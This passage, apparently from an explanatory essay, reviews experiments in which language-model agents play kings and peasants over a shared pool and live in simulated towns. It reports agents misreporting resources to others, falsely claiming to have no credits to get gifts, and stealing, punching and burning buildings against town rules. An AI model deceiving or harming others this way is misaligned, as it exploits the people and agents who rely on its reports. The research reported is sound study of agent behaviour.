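| Four equals take $15 each, then $30 in the last round | 230 | 230 |
| Peasants take $12 each in every round, and the king is patient | 281 | 213 |
| Peasants take nothing, and the king is patient | 425 | 165 |

A selfish king with foresight, like Olson's stationary bandit, would preserve the pool so that he could keep living off it. The collapses are therefore better evidence of short-sightedness than of self-interest.

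In a separate quiz, six of the models each recognised in 92% to 96% of questions that a sustainable strategy earns more over many rounds than taking a large share immediately, but the models didn't always apply this in the game. In one run, peasants left $78 for a GPT-4o-mini king, which calculated that taking $72 would earn it 25.5. It took the $72, and the pool collapsed. Taking $18 would have earned it 21 in that round and kept the pool full for the next.

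The instructions may have encouraged this mistake. They included a formula for each agent's payoff "this month" and the number of months left, but no directive to maximise its total payoff or anything else. An agent that treated the formula as its goal was pursuing only its own payoff for the current month.

Sometimes the peasants depleted the pool before the king could. Peasants running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often took as much as they could because they reasoned that the king would take whatever they left. With o4-mini, the pool usually collapsed in the first round, and the four agents ended up almost equally poor despite the king's much greater power. With Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, the results imply that each peasant took only $9 and the king took the remaining $93. The king earned 31 and each peasant earned 3.

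The peasants' fear makes sense if there is only one round or the king is short-sighted, but less so if the king is selfish and patient. Even in round 11, a king that finds at least $60 in the pool does better to leave $60 there. It gives up $20 in that round but gets back $15 as its share of what remains, and it earns another $10 in the last round even if every peasant takes the maximum.

### Kings that held back

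GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash were the only models whose kings kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. Gemini's king was especially restrained. In 11 of the 12 rounds, it took no more than an equal share of what the pool could sustain, while its peasants, who had less power, took more than theirs.

It is hard to tell whether a king that takes little in these runs is being kind or patient, because a selfish king with foresight would also hold back while future rounds remained. One GPT-4o king's stated reason for taking only a little in round 11 was that this kept the pool stable and maximised long-term payoffs. In round 12, it took about $75 on the grounds that there was no future left to protect.

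Both models sustained the pool less reliably when kings could lie. GPT-4o's pool lasted to the end in three of five runs, and Gemini's in none. Borah checked the announcements for six models and found that kings misreported the pool's size in 108 of 115 rounds. They mostly understated it, which gives peasants a reason to take less. Across those six models, the option to lie did not significantly shorten the pool's life, but it gave the king a larger share of the payoff. The instructions told kings that the number they announced did not need to be true, so the misreporting is weak evidence that they would have thought of lying on their own.

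SovSim shows how agents behave once they have a king's power. It can't show that self-interested agents create kings, because Borah assigned the roles. By Pettit's definition, every king in the experiment dominated its peasants, even if it showed restraint, because it could take everything in any round and the peasants could neither leave nor stop it.

A boss had the same position as a king but could take no more than $30. For the six models in Borah's main comparison, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. The limit helped without making the agents less selfish, which suggests that designers can reduce the harm a powerful agent does even if they can't change its motives.

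### How people behave as kings

Borah adapted SovSim from an experiment with people. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) put 280 students into groups of four, and each group played once for real money. The payoff formula was the same as in SovSim, so a group could earn between $40 and $120. Groups that shared a pool earned significantly less with a king than as equals, but the effect of a boss was not statistically significant.

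In another set of games, players started with their own money and could contribute some of it to a common fund. The possible payoffs were the same as in the pool games, so purely self-interested players would have treated the two alike. But kings took only $0.63 on average from what the peasants had contributed, far less than kings took from a shared pool. These students apparently felt freer to take from a shared pool than from money that someone else had given up.

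Borah concludes that GPT-4o came closest to the human kings in the first round, taking $17.40 where people took $18.16, but this comparison appears to rest on a misreading. Borah says the human peasants left a total of $13.41 in the pool, but no king could take $18.16 from that. In Cox and colleagues' figures, $13.41 is what each peasant left of the $30 they were allowed to take, so about $70 remained in the pool. The $18.16 is apparently how much more than $30 the average king took. If so, human kings took about $48 of the $70.

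On this reading, the kings run by GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini all took less in the first round than people did. Only the Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini kings took more, at $60 and $72.60. But the students played only once, so leaving money in the pool could not benefit them later. A purely selfish king in that position would take everything, but the students left almost a third.

### Who pays for punishment

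Communities of people often protect a shared resource by punishing those who take too much. The peasants in SovSim couldn't do this, and they couldn't talk to each other or form a coalition either, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would restrain a king if the rules allowed it.

An earlier experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Piedrahita and colleagues let agents contribute to a common fund and pay to punish each other. According to Borah's summary, models trained to reason at length before answering were more likely to avoid paying for punishment and to free-ride, benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. This lowered their own payoffs as well as the group's.

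An agent might refuse to punish even when punishment would help the group. Suppose punishing takes 3 points from the punisher and stops behaviour that would take 2 points from each of four agents, including the punisher. The group gains 5 points overall, but the punisher loses 1, so each agent would rather let another do it. A levelling coalition faces the same problem when it tries to stop a bully. Better reasoning alone may therefore not help weak agents defend themselves, because they would also need a way to share the punisher's loss.

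### Five towns with the same laws

The company Emergence AI built and ran a much more open experiment, in which agents could compete for power in simulated towns. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each, all with the same map, laws and ten roles. Each run lasted 15 days. Four towns each used a different language model, and the fifth mixed all four.

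Agents needed energy to live, and recharging cost credits. They could earn credits by winning grants, which the agents voted on, or receive them as gifts from other agents. They could also steal, punch each other and burn buildings, although the town's rules prohibited all three. Proposals passed with 70% of the vote and could change the constitution, transfer credits or permanently remove an agent.

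In the table, the Gini coefficient measures how unequally the surviving agents held credits. It is 0 if all have the same amount and rises as credits become more concentrated.

| Town | Alive at the end | Violations as a share of actions | Voting | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | Moderate activity, with real disagreement | 0.51 |
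| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | A few proposals before the town died out | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | No votes | – |
| Mixed | 3 | About 1.4% | The most active, with about 55% in favour | 0.59 |

Neither of the towns that died out ended in domination. In the Grok town, one agent punched another, the victim punched back, and within about an hour a third agent was stealing credits. Such feuds continued until everyone was dead. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few violations but also died. They must have run out of energy, because the only other way to die was to be voted out, and their town held no votes.

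The Claude town was the most peaceful, but some of its agents were dishonest. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the record of credits and found 18 cases there in which an agent asked for help by claiming to have no credits when it still had some. The mixed town had seven such cases, the Grok town four and the Gemini town three. Lying to get credits is a mild form of exploitation that is not included in a count of punches and thefts.

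Agents that settle matters by peaceful vote can still dominate one another. With ten agents, any seven could tax the other three or vote to remove them. On the first day, the Claude town passed a tax on inactive agents. The tax may have been reasonable, but the minority's safety depended on what the majority wanted, much as it does in a forager band that can expel any member.

### Power in the mixed town

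In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. Flora burned buildings throughout the run, including the home of Kade, a Claude agent. After the second fire, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the Claude agent with the same role in the all-Claude town committed none.

Flora burned other agents' homes, and for a long time nobody stopped it, but its victims did not start taking orders from it. Kade retaliated, as agents did in the Grok town. Repeated violence is therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy unless the victims begin to yield.

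Only three agents were alive at the end. Their Gini coefficient was 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three agents, so the richest must have held roughly nine-tenths of their combined credits. An agent that owns almost everything others need to stay alive could come to dominate them. But agents could still win grants, and the town's published indicators don't show whether the richest agent used its wealth to control anyone.

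The agents were very unequal in wealth but had the same formal voting power. A proposal needed 70% support to pass. If only the three survivors counted, any one of them could block a new law, because the other two made up only 67%.

The same model could also behave differently when placed with other models. Agents running on Grok committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. The rate for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the agents around it.

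The roles complicate this comparison, because some of the violence in the mixed town could have come from Gemini's instructions. Gemini played the resource strategist, whose instructions suggested building loyalty or destabilising rivals, and the conflict mediator, who was supposed to stir up productive conflict. But the mediator committed only three violations, while Mira, who had a less aggressive role, committed about a hundred.

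The agents' instructions told them to do what was best for themselves, the community, the city and the universe, so they were not purely self-interested. The instructions also suggested that agents could regain influence by asserting "social dominance" through physical acts such as punching or hugging, while warning that violence was a crime. These instructions may well explain why there was so much fighting, but they can't explain why the Claude town was peaceful and the Grok town was not, since every town had them.

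The published numbers come from one run per town, which the company chose as representative. Akkil and colleagues report that other runs followed the same general pattern but produced different numbers. The contrast between the towns is therefore more believable than any single figure, such as the Gini coefficient calculated for three survivors.

### How far the results carry over

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of kings, tyrants and rebellions, so an agent may act out a familiar story instead of working out what serves its interests. Borah tested this by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names such as "Agent D". GPT-4o still sustained the shared pool and GPT-4o-mini still depleted it, so the words alone probably didn't cause the collapses, at least in these two models. The models could still have been imitating what they had read if they recognised the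 game itself as a tragedy of the commons. Imitation is a greater concern in *Artificial Leviathan*, whose instructions used Hobbes's own vocabulary.

Results also depend heavily on the wording of instructions. One line of instructions raised Gemma's donations from none to 29% of its actions, and in the survival study described earlier, one added sentence made GPT-4o attack far less often. Each finding about "language-model agents" therefore concerns particular models given particular instructions. Someone who wants ruthless agents may need only a short instruction to get them.

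The samples are small. Hansen and colleagues ran each setting five times, and the results varied widely. In the selfish setting, for example, Qwen3-8B stayed active for 14.0 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. In SovSim, Borah configured the models to nearly always choose their most probable response, so for several models all five runs gave identical results and provided little more evidence than a single run would.

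In SovSim, the king and the peasants were also copies of the same model. A strong model ruling weaker ones might mislead them more easily, just as the stronger negotiators in Anthropic's market got better prices. *The Energy Society* and the mixed town combined models from several companies, but neither gave one model a king's powers over the others.

Finally, the models are already out of date. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models to keep down the cost of a 15-day run, and Hansen and colleagues used models small enough to run on local computers. Newer models also seem to have better foresight, the skill that mattered most in SovSim. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation of shared resources, only a small fraction of models kept the resource going, and the others failed mostly because they didn't think through the long-term consequences. Two years later, ten of Borah's eleven models kept theirs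 going in every run with equal agents, though the two games differ.

More foresight would probably prevent many of the collapses under a king, but it would not make the shares equal. With passive peasants, a patient selfish king earns 425 and each peasant 165, and the arrangement lasts until the final round. More capable agents with the same selfish goals might therefore ruin fewer resources and maintain more stable domination.
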